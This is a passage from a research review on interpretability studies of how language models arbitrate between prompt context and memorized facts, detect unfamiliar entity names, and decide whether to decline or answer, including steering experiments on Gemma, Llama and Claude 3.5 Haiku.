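Farahani and colleagues conclude that copying is easier to induce than recall. Inducing copying took a tenth of the strength, worked at all three positions (the false answer, the subject and the last token), and barely raised perplexity, a measure of how unnatural the generated text is. Recall returned only when they intervened at the false answer, and perplexity then rose sharply. The same intervention at the subject or the last token reduced copying but did not bring back the memorized answer.

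The attention patterns suggest why. After the push at the false answer, later layers of Gemma2-2B attended less to that word and more to the subject, and the memorized answer overtook the false one. By the last token, the model has already treated the false claim as true, so weakening copying there comes too late to restart recall. Copying needs only a word already in the prompt, but to recall a fact the model must both stop copying and retrieve the fact. The result also fits Paraselli and colleagues' finding that attention to a false statement weakens recall at the subject's position.

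"Easier" here refers to the strength and side effects of the intervention. If the captions are correct, steering restored recall more often than it induced copying in every model. The tenfold difference in α is hard to interpret because each layer has its own vector, and the vectors may differ in length. The models were also prompted to copy an answer from the text if there was one and otherwise to use their own knowledge. This made copying the default, and Farahani and colleagues acknowledge that it may have shaped the result.

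Other evidence on this asymmetry is mixed. Zhao and colleagues found that every method they compared was better at turning memorized answers into in-context ones than the reverse. *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* (Lou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler direction, the average activation for a question alone minus the average for the same question after a false passage. On swapped names, it raised memorized answers by 8 to 48 points and in-context answers by 6 to 19. Llama, Gemma and Mistral moved further towards memory than towards the prompt, and only Qwen did the opposite. The size of the shift also depends on the starting point, since a model that already copies from the prompt most of the time has little room to copy more.

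### What a successful direction proves

All these experiments show that changing the activations along some direction can change the source of the answer, but not that the model normally makes the choice there. *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables* (2026) makes the same point about vectors that stand in for examples in a prompt. Such a vector can induce a behaviour without capturing the whole mechanism behind it.

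A direction may work by disrupting something the choice depends on. The arbitration vector restores recall by breaking the model's attention to the false answer, but an unsteered model might keep its memorized answer for a different reason, such as stronger recall. At a steering strength of 100, the generated text collapsed even though the scores for the desired answer often stayed high, so we can't tell from the scores alone whether the model is working normally. Steering with random vectors of the same length would help separate a direction's specific effect from general disruption.

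SpARE has a different weakness. It selects features only by how well they predict whether the model will answer from the prompt or from memory. Models tend to keep their memorized answers more often for well-known subjects, so SpARE could select a feature that responds to well-known subjects. Strengthening that feature might improve recall without affecting any preference between the prompt and memory.

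Lou and colleagues steered models on questions without a false passage, so the models had no conflicting sources to choose between. Steering towards memory still lowered accuracy from 100 percent to between 81 and 98 percent, depending on the dataset, so the direction does more than select a source.

They also calculated directions from passages that agreed with memory or were irrelevant to the question. In Li and colleagues' ParaConflict dataset, the original direction raised memorized answers from 16 to 87 percent, but the direction from irrelevant passages raised them to 74 percent. Much of the effect may therefore come from counteracting the influence of having any text before the question. Steering towards the prompt was more specific to conflicts. The original direction raised in-context answers from 82 to 97 percent, while the direction from irrelevant passages raised them only to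 83 percent.

A third check compared the direction with one computed from a random split of the data. The random-split direction had almost no effect, but that may be only because the vector was very short. The averages of two random halves are nearly the same, so the difference between them is tiny unless the researchers rescaled it.

Minder and colleagues have the strongest evidence that a model uses the direction itself. They found this direction by swapping values between ordinary runs, and versions of Llama that separated instructions to use the prompt from instructions to use memory more clearly along it also followed those instructions better. But both findings come from prompts with an instruction about which source to use. Changing the direction's value also affects answers without such an instruction, which shows that later layers respond to the value but not that a false claim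 about Poland normally changes it. The search could also pick any direction that flipped the answer, and other sets of layers could flip it too.

A more direct test would hold the component at a neutral value and give the model an ordinary conflict between the prompt and its memory. If the model's choices stopped depending on the things that usually affect them, such as the wording of the question, the model would need this component to choose. If its choices stayed the same, it would have another way to make them.

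There is also some evidence that steering triggers the processing the model normally uses to answer from the prompt. When SpARE steered Llama3-8B towards the prompt at layer 15, the distribution of values in the residual stream became more skewed from layer 19 onwards. The same happened in unsteered runs where the model answered from the prompt. However, the skew appears after the steered layer, so it might accompany copying from the prompt regardless of what causes the copying.

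### Three signals at different points

The three main studies used different contrasts, positions and models, so they may not have found the same signal.

| Study | What differs between the groups of runs | Position changed | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minder and colleagues | The instruction about which source to use | Last token | 16 in Llama-3.1-8B |
| Zhao and colleagues | The source of the model's own answer | Last token | 12–15 in Llama2-7B, 13–16 in Llama3-8B, 23–25 and 29–31 in Gemma2-9B |
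| Farahani and colleagues | Whether the sentence is relevant to the question | The false answer (all three positions for inducing copying) | 2–6 to restore recall, 5–12 to induce copying |

The first two agree closely in the 8-billion-parameter Llama models, where both act at the last token, in layers at or just before the middle of the network. This may also help explain why Fouilhé and colleagues saw the preference for one city emerge only in the second half. The earlier signal might only determine which answer later layers retrieve, without yet favoring either city. In Gemma2-9B, which has 42 layers, SpARE acted later, but a separate test of single layers again found the strongest effect in the middle.

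The arbitration vector restores recall at an earlier stage, before the false answer has reached the last token. A model could first mark a claim as relevant, then set a preference between sources at the last token, and finally fetch an answer. No one has tested this sequence by changing all three signals in one model. The three studies tested only models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, although Lou and colleagues report that their own direction also works in larger ones. Steering either way with the arbitration vector was weaker in OLMo-2-1B than in the two larger models when the question came first.

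The size of an effect can also vary between experiments. SpARE raised in-context answers on swapped names by 35 points in Llama3-8B, but by only 3 points when Lou and colleagues applied it to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They also compared three ways of steering Gemma-2-9B towards memory. Memorized answers rose from 33 percent to 59 percent with Minder's direction, 77 percent with SpARE and 81 percent with their own direction. A direction can also work better on some sets of facts than on others. The direction that Lou and colleagues learned from swapped names raised memorized answers from 16 to 84 percent on ParaConflict, but only from 36 to 39 percent on CounterFact.

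### One dimension or two

A single direction puts the prompt and the model's memory at opposite ends, so moving towards one means moving away from the other. This suits questions where the two give incompatible answers, but often the prompt supports what the model remembers or adds information that memory lacks. A value near zero could then mean that both sources contribute strongly or that neither contributes.

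*Multi-Step Knowledge Interaction Analysis via Rank-2 Subspace Disentanglement* (Islam, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2025) tested Minder's approach on such cases with three models and four sets of questions. Along one direction, the values for conflicting, supportive and irrelevant passages overlapped and averaged close to zero. Two perpendicular directions, one for the prompt and one for the model's memory, captured nearly all the variation between the cases. When Islam and colleagues set both values by hand, 83 to 96 percent of the models' answers matched those they gave with a written instruction.

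With the second direction, Islam and colleagues could also weaken memory without strengthening the prompt. Among 450 replies by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prompts with source texts, a larger model judged 243 to contain hallucinations. Reducing the memory component lowered this to 202, and increasing the prompt component as well lowered it to 193. An earlier method that did not use these directions reduced hallucinations more, and Islam and colleagues accept that the memory direction is neither the only cause of hallucination nor a complete one. The memory component's share of the two components averaged 54 percent in replies with hallucinations and 51 percent in the others.

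Memory may take up more than one direction. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) split the activations of Qwen2.5-1.5B into groups of directions without specifying what to look for. Two of these groups mattered for passing on memorized facts. One contained knowledge about the phrase at the current position, and the other contained knowledge that did not depend on the current word.

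Two dimensions still don't account for declining to answer. Farahani and colleagues instructed the models in the prompt never to say they didn't know, and Minder and colleagues scored only the in-context and memorized answers. In such a test, a model with little support from either the prompt or its memory has to guess, and the same directions might have different effects if it could decline.

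## How does a model register that it does not know an entity?

The experiments on prompt and memory did not cover declining to answer. To decline because it lacks knowledge, a model needs an internal signal that it has no stored information about the entity. Its activations at an unfamiliar name, such as Michael Batkin, must therefore differ from those at a familiar one, such as Michael Jordan, in a way that later layers can use. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found features in Google's Gemma 2 models that distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones. Strengthening one of these features made the chat version decline almost every time. Later experiments confirmed that the features detect unfamiliar names, but suggested that the model may rely on them very little.

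### Sorting names by what the model can recall

Ferrando and colleagues took 7,487 basketball players, 10,895 films, 7,904 cities and 8,448 songs from Wikidata, a public database of facts. They asked Gemma 2 2B and 9B to complete sentences about these entities, such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by". The sentences covered attributes such as a player's birthplace and teams, a film's director and cast, a city's country and population, and a song's artist and album.

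An entity counted as known if the model got at least two attributes right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. The researchers dropped entities with exactly one right answer. The labels describe what a particular model can recall, so the same film can be known to one model and unknown to another.

The researchers acknowledge that the labels are noisy. A model can guess a city's country from the sound of its name, or know a film well but fail on the few attributes that Wikidata lists. They wanted only a reasonable separation between the two groups. They used half of the entities to find features, a tenth to choose settings and the rest to test the results.

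### The separation score

The researchers used sparse autoencoders to split the residual stream at the last token of each name into features. They then scored every feature in every layer by how much more often it was active on one group than on the other:

s_unknown = f_unknown − f_known

Here f_unknown is the fraction of unknown entities that activate the feature, and f_known is the fraction of known entities that do. A feature scores 1 if it is active on every unknown entity and no known one, and 0 if it is equally common in both groups. The score for detecting known entities is f_known − f_unknown.

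A feature might detect only unknown films, so the researchers ranked features by their lowest score across the four types. The table illustrates this with invented numbers for two features.

| | Players | Films | Cities | Songs | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A, active on unknown / known | 70% / 10% | 65% / 15% | 60% / 5% | 60% / 15% | |
| Feature A, score | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
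| Feature B, active on unknown / known | 20% / 10% | 97% / 2% | 15% / 10% | 30% / 10% | |
| Feature B, score | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

Feature B is almost perfect for films, but feature A ranks higher because it works for every type. The researchers also excluded features that were active on more than 2 percent of random tokens, since those would respond to much more than names.

In Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, the best scores rose through the early layers, peaked around layer 9 and then levelled off. The features that worked across all four types were also concentrated in the middle layers. This order fits the recall route, in which early MLP sublayers first add stored attributes to the representation of the name. The features may respond to whether that step retrieved any attributes, although the order of the layers alone doesn't prove this.

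The top known-entity feature was active on "Michael Jordan", "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine". Slightly changing these famous names to "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine" activated the top unknown-entity feature instead. Ferrando and colleagues also tested the two features on sentences about companies, artworks and invented fantasy places, and concluded that they are highly general.

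### Do the features detect missing knowledge?

Ferrando and colleagues ran a test that doesn't depend on the labels. They collected the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended and measured how often each model's top features were active on them.

| Model | Unknown-entity feature active | Known-entity feature active |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76% | 13.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 55% | 22% |
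| Gemma 2 2B | 53% | 6% |

The difference is in the expected direction in all three models, but the unknown-entity feature did not activate on almost half of the titles in both Gemma models. In Gemma 2 2B, neither feature was active on at least 41 percent of the titles. An inactive unknown-entity feature is therefore weak evidence that a model knows a song. Some titles may also have appeared in the training data, for example if an older song has the same name.

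The features may instead track only how predictable a word is. "Submarine" is easier to predict after "Yellow" than after "Turquoise", whatever the model knows about the Beatles. On ordinary web text, a token's probability had a correlation of only 0.067 with the activity of Gemma 2 2B's known-entity feature and zero with that of its unknown-entity feature. But each feature was active on less than 1 percent of tokens, so these correlations would barely reflect a link that exists only within names. Ferrando and colleagues did find that tokens tended to be somewhat less probable when the unknown-entity feature was active on them.

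Two years later, Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, repeated the detection test on 800 of the original test entities. They measured AUROC, the chance that a feature correctly ranks a randomly chosen pair of one known and one unknown entity. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The known-entity feature scored 0.874 and the unknown-entity feature 0.745.

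The pattern also appears in a much larger model, Qwen3.6-27B. *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration* (Vicentino, 2026) reports a feature with an AUROC of 0.814, again near the middle of the network. A linear probe did about as well, so the sparse autoencoder made the signal easier to interpret but no more accurate.

Names that are obviously invented are easier to detect. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B about real places and invented ones such as "Norlandia". A linear probe separated the two groups perfectly from layer 5 onwards. Part of this signal comes from the spelling, because the length of the name's input vector, before any layer has processed it, was enough to classify 83 percent of names correctly. But one attention head in layer 9 also separated obscure real entities from common ones almost perfectly,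 which suggests the model's activations reflect degrees of familiarity.

### Steering a chat model towards declining

To test whether the features affect behaviour, Ferrando and colleagues turned the sentences into questions for the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. They asked 100 questions about unknown entities and counted replies that contained common phrases for declining, such as a statement that the model lacks access to the information. Without intervention, the model declined some questions in every category.

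They then steered the model by adding a feature's direction, multiplied by 400 to 550, at the last token of the name and at the tokens that close the user's message. With the unknown-entity feature, the model declined nearly 100 percent of the questions. It also declined to answer about a well-known basketball player. The known-entity feature only slightly lowered the number of declined questions, but it could still cause a hallucination. The unmodified model declined to answer about a non-existent player called Wilson Brown, but made up an answer when the researchers strengthened the known-entity feature. As a control, they repeated the steering with 10 random features from the same layer at the same strength.

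Adding a direction can't show that the model needs it, so they also removed the unknown-entity direction from the model's weights. For every matrix W whose output goes into the residual stream, they calculated

W_new = W − W dᵀd

where d is the direction, written as a row vector of length one. This subtracts the part of each row that points along d. If d is (1, 0), for instance, the row (3, 4) becomes (0, 4). No component can then write anything along that direction. The edited model declined far fewer questions, which is stronger evidence that the direction matters. However, the edit applies to every layer and every token, so it also removes anything else the model represents along d, including anything that later tokens need to word the reply.

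The effects were similar but weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Llama already declined most questions about unknown entities, so the researchers also tested it on known ones. Steering with the unknown-entity feature made it decline more often, and removing that feature's direction made it decline less often. Steering with the known-entity feature did not make it decline less often.

The researchers also asked Gemma whether it was sure that it knew an entity. It favoured "yes" even for unknown names, so its answer was a poor guide to what it could recall. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature on known names lowered the logit of "yes" relative to "no", and strengthening the known-entity feature on unknown names raised it slightly. The same features can therefore influence both whether a model declines to answer and how it describes its own knowledge.

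### Why failed recall and declining may share a cause

An unfamiliar name also changes the last step of recall, in which attention heads extract an attribute from the name. Using activation patching, Ferrando and colleagues found that Gemma 2 2B recalls facts by roughly the same route as the older models. Two of its most important extraction heads are L18H5 (layer 18, head 5) and L20H3 (layer 20, head 3). For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, L18H5 promotes "Clippers" and "Raptors", and L20H3 promotes "NBA" and "basketball". Both heads attend much more to the names of known entities than to those of unknown ones.

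The features can cause this difference. An attention head scores each earlier token by comparing the current token's query vector with the earlier token's key vector. Adding the unknown-entity direction at the name changes the name's key and can therefore lower its score. In Gemma 2 2B, steering with the unknown-entity feature reduced attention to the name even when the entity was known, and steering with the known-entity feature increased attention to unknown names.

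To check that the effect was specific to these features, the researchers compared each one with 10 random features on 100 prompts. The table shows the number of comparisons, out of 10, in which the entity feature's effect, averaged over later attention heads, was significantly larger in the expected direction.

| Model | Known-entity feature raises attention | Unknown-entity feature lowers attention |
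|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The exception is Gemma 2 9B, where the top unknown-entity feature hardly lowered attention. The second-ranked feature lowered it in 9 of 10 comparisons, so a different feature may play this role in that model.

These results suggest that when a name is unfamiliar, the same signal weakens the attention heads that would fetch an attribute and makes a chat model more likely to say that it doesn't know.

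It is less certain whether weaker extraction causes the model to decline. It might, since no answer then has a high logit, or the signal might promote declining through a separate path. Researchers could test this by lowering the attention of L18H5 and L20H3 without changing the feature and checking whether the chat model declines. The two experiments also used different strengths. In the comparison with random features, α was 100 in the Gemma models, a quarter or less of the strength that made Gemma decline.

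### A base model's features in a chat model

The sparse autoencoders learned their features from the base version of Gemma, but the features still affected the chat version. This is possible because post-training starts from the base model's weights, so many directions keep their meaning.

A signal for whether an entity is known already helps a base model predict how a text continues, because the model can use it to either recall facts about a name or expect something more general. Google then trained the chat model partly on examples that encourage it to decline when it would otherwise hallucinate. Training could teach this quickly by connecting the existing signal to a new kind of reply, and Ferrando and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning repurposed the existing mechanism. Anthropic researchers found a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which declines such questions by default unless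 known-entity features suppress that response.

Galeone and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. They built one direction from words that open a cautious reply, such as "Unfortunately", minus words that open a confident one, and a second direction from words typical of a refusal. Fine-tuning barely changed the angle between these directions, but it moved activations along the cautious direction. In the base model, real entities scored 23 points higher on that direction than fake ones, while in the chat model fake entities scored 50 points higher than real ones.

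This fits the idea that fine-tuning left the output vocabulary largely unchanged and changed which names lead towards cautious words. It doesn't show that the change works through Ferrando's features, because the researchers chose the words for these directions by hand. A full test would track the unknown-entity feature during fine-tuning and measure when its effect on declining appears.

### Steering beyond the normal range

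Ferrando and colleagues made Gemma decline to answer by adding a vector about twice as long as the residual stream. Their examples show that the result is sensitive to the steering strength. When asked where the little-known player Leo Barnhorst was born, Gemma answered "Berlin, Germany" without steering and "Germany" at a strength of 100. It declined at 200, 300 and 400. At 500, it called him a professional soccer player, and at higher strengths many of its replies began with stray characters.

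Che and Li tested whether the same features matter at values they reach in ordinary use. They first repeated the original steering at α = 400 on 400 questions about unknown entities, which raised the share of questions the model declined from 33 to 79 percent. The original study's method of counting set phrases for declining would have given 92 percent instead of 79, so some replies contained such a phrase without actually declining.

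Then they changed the feature only at the last token of the name, on 400 new questions:

| Unknown-entity feature | Value | Questions declined |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | median 4.8, maximum 31.7 | 37.0% |
| Set near the top of its normal range | 15.5 | 38.5% |
| Set to the value that the original steering reaches | 117.8 | 49.0% |

Steering at the name alone made no clear difference when the value was high but normal. An extreme value made a difference of only 12 points, compared with 46 points when the steering also covered the later tokens. Much of the original effect therefore seems to come from steering the tokens after the name, where the model is about to begin its reply.

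In another test, Che and Li paired 148 questions about known entities with similar questions about unknown ones. The model declined 27.7 points more often when the entity was unknown. Copying the unknown-entity feature's value from each unknown name to its known partner reproduced only 12 percent of this gap, or about 3 points, and copying in the other direction removed 7 percent. For the known-entity feature, the figures were 5 and 20 percent. None of the four effects was statistically distinguishable from zero.

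The known-entity feature also failed to explain why a familiar name helps recall. Gemma's accuracy was 11.2 points higher when questions used an entity's common name, such as *Battlefield Play4Free*, instead of a rare one, such as "BFP4F". Copying the whole residual stream from the common name to the rare one recovered almost all of this gain, but copying only the feature recovered none, so the information that helps recall is elsewhere in the residual stream.

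Familiarity may instead depend on many features together. Che and Li calculated a broader direction, the average activation for unknown names minus the average for known ones. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying the value along this direction from unknown to known names reproduced 89 percent of the difference in declining between the two groups. Copying it from known to unknown names removed only 7 percent, possibly because other components carry the same information. In Gemma 2 2B, the figures were 27 and 61 percent. A signal for unfamiliar names can therefore affect declining at the values it normally takes, even though the single published feature has little effect.

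These findings are compatible with the result that removing the direction from all of Gemma's weights made it decline less. Che and Li changed the feature only at the name, while the weight edit also affected every later token. The direction may matter more when the model forms its reply than when it first processes the name.

Related features have also failed to steer other models. Vicentino found that steering with the single best feature in Qwen3.6-27B did not change how often the model declined to answer. Removing 200 features raised wrong answers on questions about known entities from 62 to 77 percent and reduced correct ones from 8 percent to zero. Galeone and colleagues found a feature in layer 22 of Gemma 2 2B that was active on 88 percent of fake entities and no real ones, but amplifying it up to 50 times did not make the model decline more often.

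Even successful steering may change only the start of a reply. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) found directions in Qwen3-1.7B's activations that turned most invented answers into replies that opened like a refusal. Only about a third of these replies went on to decline, and the rest went back to answering. Forcing the same opening words without changing any activations worked equally well.

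### An experiment in English and Arabic

*Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, a small experiment that Al-Qurashi posted on a forum in 2026, tried a different kind of steering in two languages, using the base model and transcoder features. For "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the model gave "basketball" a probability of 72.8 percent. With Michael Batkin in the same prompt, its top answer was "golf", and "basketball" had 3.4 percent.

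Al-Qurashi took 4,697 features that were active for Jordan but not for Batkin and added them to the Batkin prompt. At double strength, basketball became the top answer with 12.5 percent, but at five times normal strength it fell to 1.6 percent. In Arabic, the word for "ball", which begins the Arabic word for basketball, rose from 18.7 to 28.0 percent at normal strength but fell to 5.2 percent at double strength. The equivalent Arabic steering for the Eiffel Tower still worked at double strength, but it promoted Dubai, which was also the model's incorrect top answer for the real tower.

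This is weak evidence about recognition. The thousands of features specific to Jordan probably include some that represent basketball itself, so adding them may supply the answer rather than signal that the name is familiar. Removing them from the Jordan prompt lowered the probability of basketball by about as much as removing the same number of random features. Al-Qurashi tested steering on only three pairs of entities, and the difference between the languages could be due to how little Arabic text was in the model's training data.

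### Recognising a name and knowing the fact

Even a perfect detector of familiar names would not show whether a model can answer a particular question. In "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by", the name comes before the words that specify what to recall. A token can only receive information from earlier tokens, so a feature at the name can't depend on whether the words that follow are about the director or the running time. The labels don't separate these questions either, because a film counts as known if the model can recall its director and genre, even if it gets the running time wrong.

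Ferrando and colleagues therefore also looked for a signal at the end of the prompt, after the model has processed the whole question. They used chat models and excluded every question that the model declined, leaving only correct and wrong answers. For each feature, they compared its average activation before the two kinds of answer:

t = (μ_correct − μ_wrong) / √(σ²_correct / n_correct + σ²_wrong / n_wrong)

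Here μ is the average activation, σ² its variance and n the number of answers. Suppose a feature averages 2 before 200 correct answers and 3 before 200 wrong ones, with a variance of 4 in both groups. The difference between the averages is −1 and the denominator is 0.2, so t is −5, much further from zero than chance would normally produce. As with the entity features, the researchers chose features that worked across entity types.

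The best result came from the chat version of the first-generation Gemma 2B. A feature in layer 13 of 18 tended to be more active before wrong answers and predicted them with an AUROC of 73.2 percent. The test covered films, cities and songs. It left out players because the model declined almost every question about them. In ordinary text, the feature was most active in sentences about undisclosed or missing information, such as one about a fire whose cause "remains under investigation". It also raised the logits of words related to the unknown. Features in Gemma 2 9B separated correct from wrong answers in a similar way.

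An AUROC of 73.2 percent means that in about 27 of 100 pairs of a correct and a wrong answer, the feature was more active before the correct one. The feature is too inaccurate to be used alone to decide when a model should decline. The researchers measured only how well it predicts errors, so it's unclear whether the model uses it. But every wrong answer in the test came from a question that the model did not decline, so a sign of uncertainty can be present without making the model decline.

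## What decides whether an assistant declines or answers?

After a model detects an unfamiliar name, it needs further steps to write a reply that says so. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced some of these steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They found that Haiku, when acting as an assistant, declines by default and answers when other features switch this default off.

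### Guessing as plain text, declining as an assistant

When the researchers gave Haiku the plain text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it continued with "Pickleball" and added that this is a paddle sport. This is a sensible continuation because sentences of this form usually end with the name of a sport, and a model with no information about Batkin can only pick one.

Lindsey and colleagues then put the question in chat format, with a user asking an assistant which sport Batkin plays and requesting a one-word answer. Haiku generated an apology stating that it could find no definitive record of a sports figure with that name. It assigned a probability of 99.7 percent to "I", the first word of the apology. The network was the same in both cases. They attribute the difference to fine-tuning, which trains the model not to guess when it acts as the assistant.

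To see what produced the "I", they built a transcoder with 30 million features and drew an attribution graph for that word. In the graph, features related to sports, which push the model to name a sport, compete with can't-answer features, which push it to begin an apology. The can't-answer features are also active in other texts when an assistant questions the premise of a request or says that it lacks information.

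Two sources activate the can't-answer features:

- **Chat formatting.** Some features are active in almost any exchange between a user and an assistant, and they feed directly into the can't-answer features. Declining therefore has support before the model has processed anything specific about the question.
- **Unfamiliar names.** The words "Michael" and "Batkin", along with a general feature for first names, activate a group of unfamiliar-name features, which add to the can't-answer features. This group also seems to be on by default, so the model treats a name as unfamiliar unless something indicates otherwise.

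These features are labeled "unfamiliar name" because of the role they play in the graph. Based only on the texts that activate them, they seem to respond to surnames in general.

Claude also begins refusals of harmful requests with "I", so that opening alone doesn't show that this circuit produced the response. When Claude was asked to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, which form a toxic gas when mixed, the path to "I" ran through features for dangerous chemicals and harmful requests.

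### How a familiar name removes the default

Haiku answered the Michael Jordan question with "Basketball" at a probability of 99.9 percent. An ordinary attribution graph can't show why the model didn't decline, because it includes only active features and the can't-answer features were nearly inactive. Ameisen and colleagues describe how the researchers got around this by comparing the two prompts. They kept features that were active on at least one prompt and looked for whatever suppressed the can't-answer features on the Jordan question.

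Features specific to Michael Jordan inhibited the can't-answer features directly. They also activated more general known-entity and known-answer features, which inhibited the can't-answer features too. These more general features are active when a user asks about people or things the assistant probably has information about.

In an attribution graph, these influences add up. The total input to a feature t is

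h_t = Σ a_s · w_{s→t}

where a_s is the activation of an earlier feature s, and w_{s→t} is the strength of its connection to t, which is negative if s inhibits t. The feature becomes active only if the total passes a threshold. The following table applies this to a can't-answer feature with a threshold of 1. All the numbers are invented.

| Input from | Michael Batkin | Michael Jordan | A researcher whose name the model recognises |
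|---|---|---|---|
| Chat formatting | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| Unfamiliar-name features | +3 | 0 | 0 |
| Known-entity and known-answer features | 0 | −5 | −1.5 |
| Total | 5 | −3 | 0.5 |
| Can't-answer feature | Active | Inactive | Inactive |

Nothing cancels the default for Batkin, while for Jordan the inhibition far exceeds the default. The last column shows that weak recognition can have the same result as strong recognition, because the total only has to fall below the threshold. No term in the sum depends on whether the model can produce the fact the user wants.

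### Switching the default on and off

Lindsey and colleagues tested the circuit by changing one group of features at a time in the original model. They set the group to a multiple of its normal activation, using positive multiples to strengthen it and negative ones to push it in the opposite direction.

| Question | Group changed | Strength | Most likely openings of the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batkin's sport | None | | "I" (start of an apology) 99.7% |
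| Batkin's sport | Known-answer | +5 | Chess 51%, tennis 14%, "I" 9% |
| Batkin's sport | Can't-answer | −10 | Chess 39%, tennis 11.5% |
| Batkin's sport | Unfamiliar-name | −20 | Chess 88%, soccer 2% |
| Jordan's sport | None | | Basketball 99.9% |
| Jordan's sport | Known-answer | −20 | An opening that led to words such as "Hypothetical", "Playoffs" or "Underspecified" 91% |
| Jordan's sport | Can't-answer | +20 | "I" 54%, basketball 34%, "None" 11% |
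| Jordan's sport | Unfamiliar-name | +20 | Basketball 99% |

All three interventions on the Batkin question led the model to make up an answer naming a sport, and chess ranked first each time. Even without an intervention, chess was the only sport among the five most likely ways for its answer to begin, with a probability of 0.01 percent. The sports features therefore seem to have been producing this guess already, but the apology outweighed it until the interventions.

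The Jordan question creates the same general push towards naming a sport, but a separate path also leads from the model's features for Jordan to "basketball". This resembles the additive recall that Chughtai and colleagues found in Pythia. The general push alone can produce an invented answer, which is why such an answer is at least of the right kind, in this case a sport.

Inhibiting the known-answer features on the Jordan question produced hedges such as "Hypothetical" and "Underspecified", as expected from the circuit. But it also produced "Playoffs", which is not a hedge, so the intervention may also have disrupted the model more broadly. Activating the can't-answer features directly gave a clearer result, making an apology the most likely reply.

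The last row of the table is the main exception. Strengthening the unfamiliar-name features did not make the model decline to answer about Jordan, and strengthening them further broke the model without making it decline. Inhibition from Jordan's features could explain why a small increase fails, but if the effects simply added up, a large enough increase should eventually outweigh that inhibition. Either the connection from the unfamiliar-name features to the can't-answer features is weaker on this prompt, or the circuit includes something missing from the graph.

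A later experiment on other features shows that a plausible label can mislead. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features that are both active on the word "green" and promote similar words. When the prompt asked for the colour of grass, inhibiting one changed the answer to "Red", while inhibiting the other had no effect. The second feature mainly feeds into features for the numerical colour codes used in programming, and inhibiting it did change the answer when the question asked for the code for green. Similarly, a feature that responds to unfamiliar surnames could mainly influence something other than the decision to decline.

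### A paper that Andrej Karpathy did not write

The interventions on Batkin created hallucinations artificially, but Lindsey and colleagues also studied one that occurred without steering. When a user asked for one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks". This is a famous paper in Karpathy's field, deep learning, but he was not one of its authors.

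Haiku declined the same request about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who co-authored the study. It said he might be a researcher or author but that it couldn't confidently name a paper of his. The graph looked much like the one for Batkin. Chat formatting and two unfamiliar-name features activated the can't-answer features, and none of the known-answer features the researchers had identified were active.

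Activating those known-answer features at a strength of 5 made Haiku write that Batson had written several papers and worked in areas like computer science, but it still gave no title. At 15, it called him an American author and credited him with "The Batson Principle", an invented work about business ethics. The can't-answer and unfamiliar-name features were already almost inactive at the lower strength, so suppressing them was not enough to make Haiku invent a title. Other parts of the network must also have supported the cautious reply.

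On the Karpathy question, several of the known-entity and known-answer features from the Jordan question were also active, though more weakly. The researchers inhibited these features to see whether their weak activity mattered. They measured activity in the unfamiliar-name and can't-answer groups as a percentage of the maximum activity without intervention. Before the inhibition, both groups were at 16 percent or less. At a strength of −5, the unfamiliar-name group rose to 63 percent and the can't-answer group to 32 percent. At −10, they rose to 80 and 57 percent.

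With enough inhibition, Haiku declined, apologising that it could not name a specific paper without more context. It still treated Karpathy as a familiar name, adding that he had written many influential papers.

These results support the idea that recognising Karpathy's name helped cause the error. But the known-answer group was at 28 percent of its reference level on the Batkin question, which Haiku declined, and at no more than 16 percent on the Karpathy question, which it answered. If both measurements use the same scale, the group's overall level alone can't explain why the replies differed. Features specific to Karpathy may have added their own inhibition, as Jordan's did, or different members of the group may matter for questions about sports and questions about papers.

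### Recognising a name without retrieving the fact

The Karpathy error is possible because the model seems to use different processes to judge whether it can answer and to find the answer. Recognising the name is enough to activate known-entity features, which inhibit the can't-answer features. Finding a title requires the model to connect Karpathy with a particular paper, and nothing in the circuit requires this to happen before the can't-answer features are inhibited.

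The order of the words in the reply adds to the problem. Haiku began with "One notable paper by Andrej Karpathy is", so by the time it needed a title, it was several words past the point where an apology usually appears. The model's information about Karpathy points towards deep learning, and the ImageNet paper is among the best-known works on that subject. Lindsey and colleagues describe the result as a reasonable guess by a model that has already committed to giving an answer. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) later examined why models hallucinate instead of abstaining.

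The model may even have stored the correct information. In one of the full replies that Lindsey and colleagues print, Haiku first names the ImageNet paper, then attributes it mainly to other people, and then names "Deep Visual-Semantic Alignments for Generating Image Descriptions", which Karpathy did co-author. It was therefore partly right for the known-answer features to be active. They let the model begin an answer but did not ensure that the correct title came first.

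Familiarity is probably a useful shortcut most of the time, since a model that recognises a famous athlete can usually name the sport. The shortcut fails when the person is famous but the requested detail is obscure. It can also fail when the model has learned a fact about someone whose name it barely recognises.

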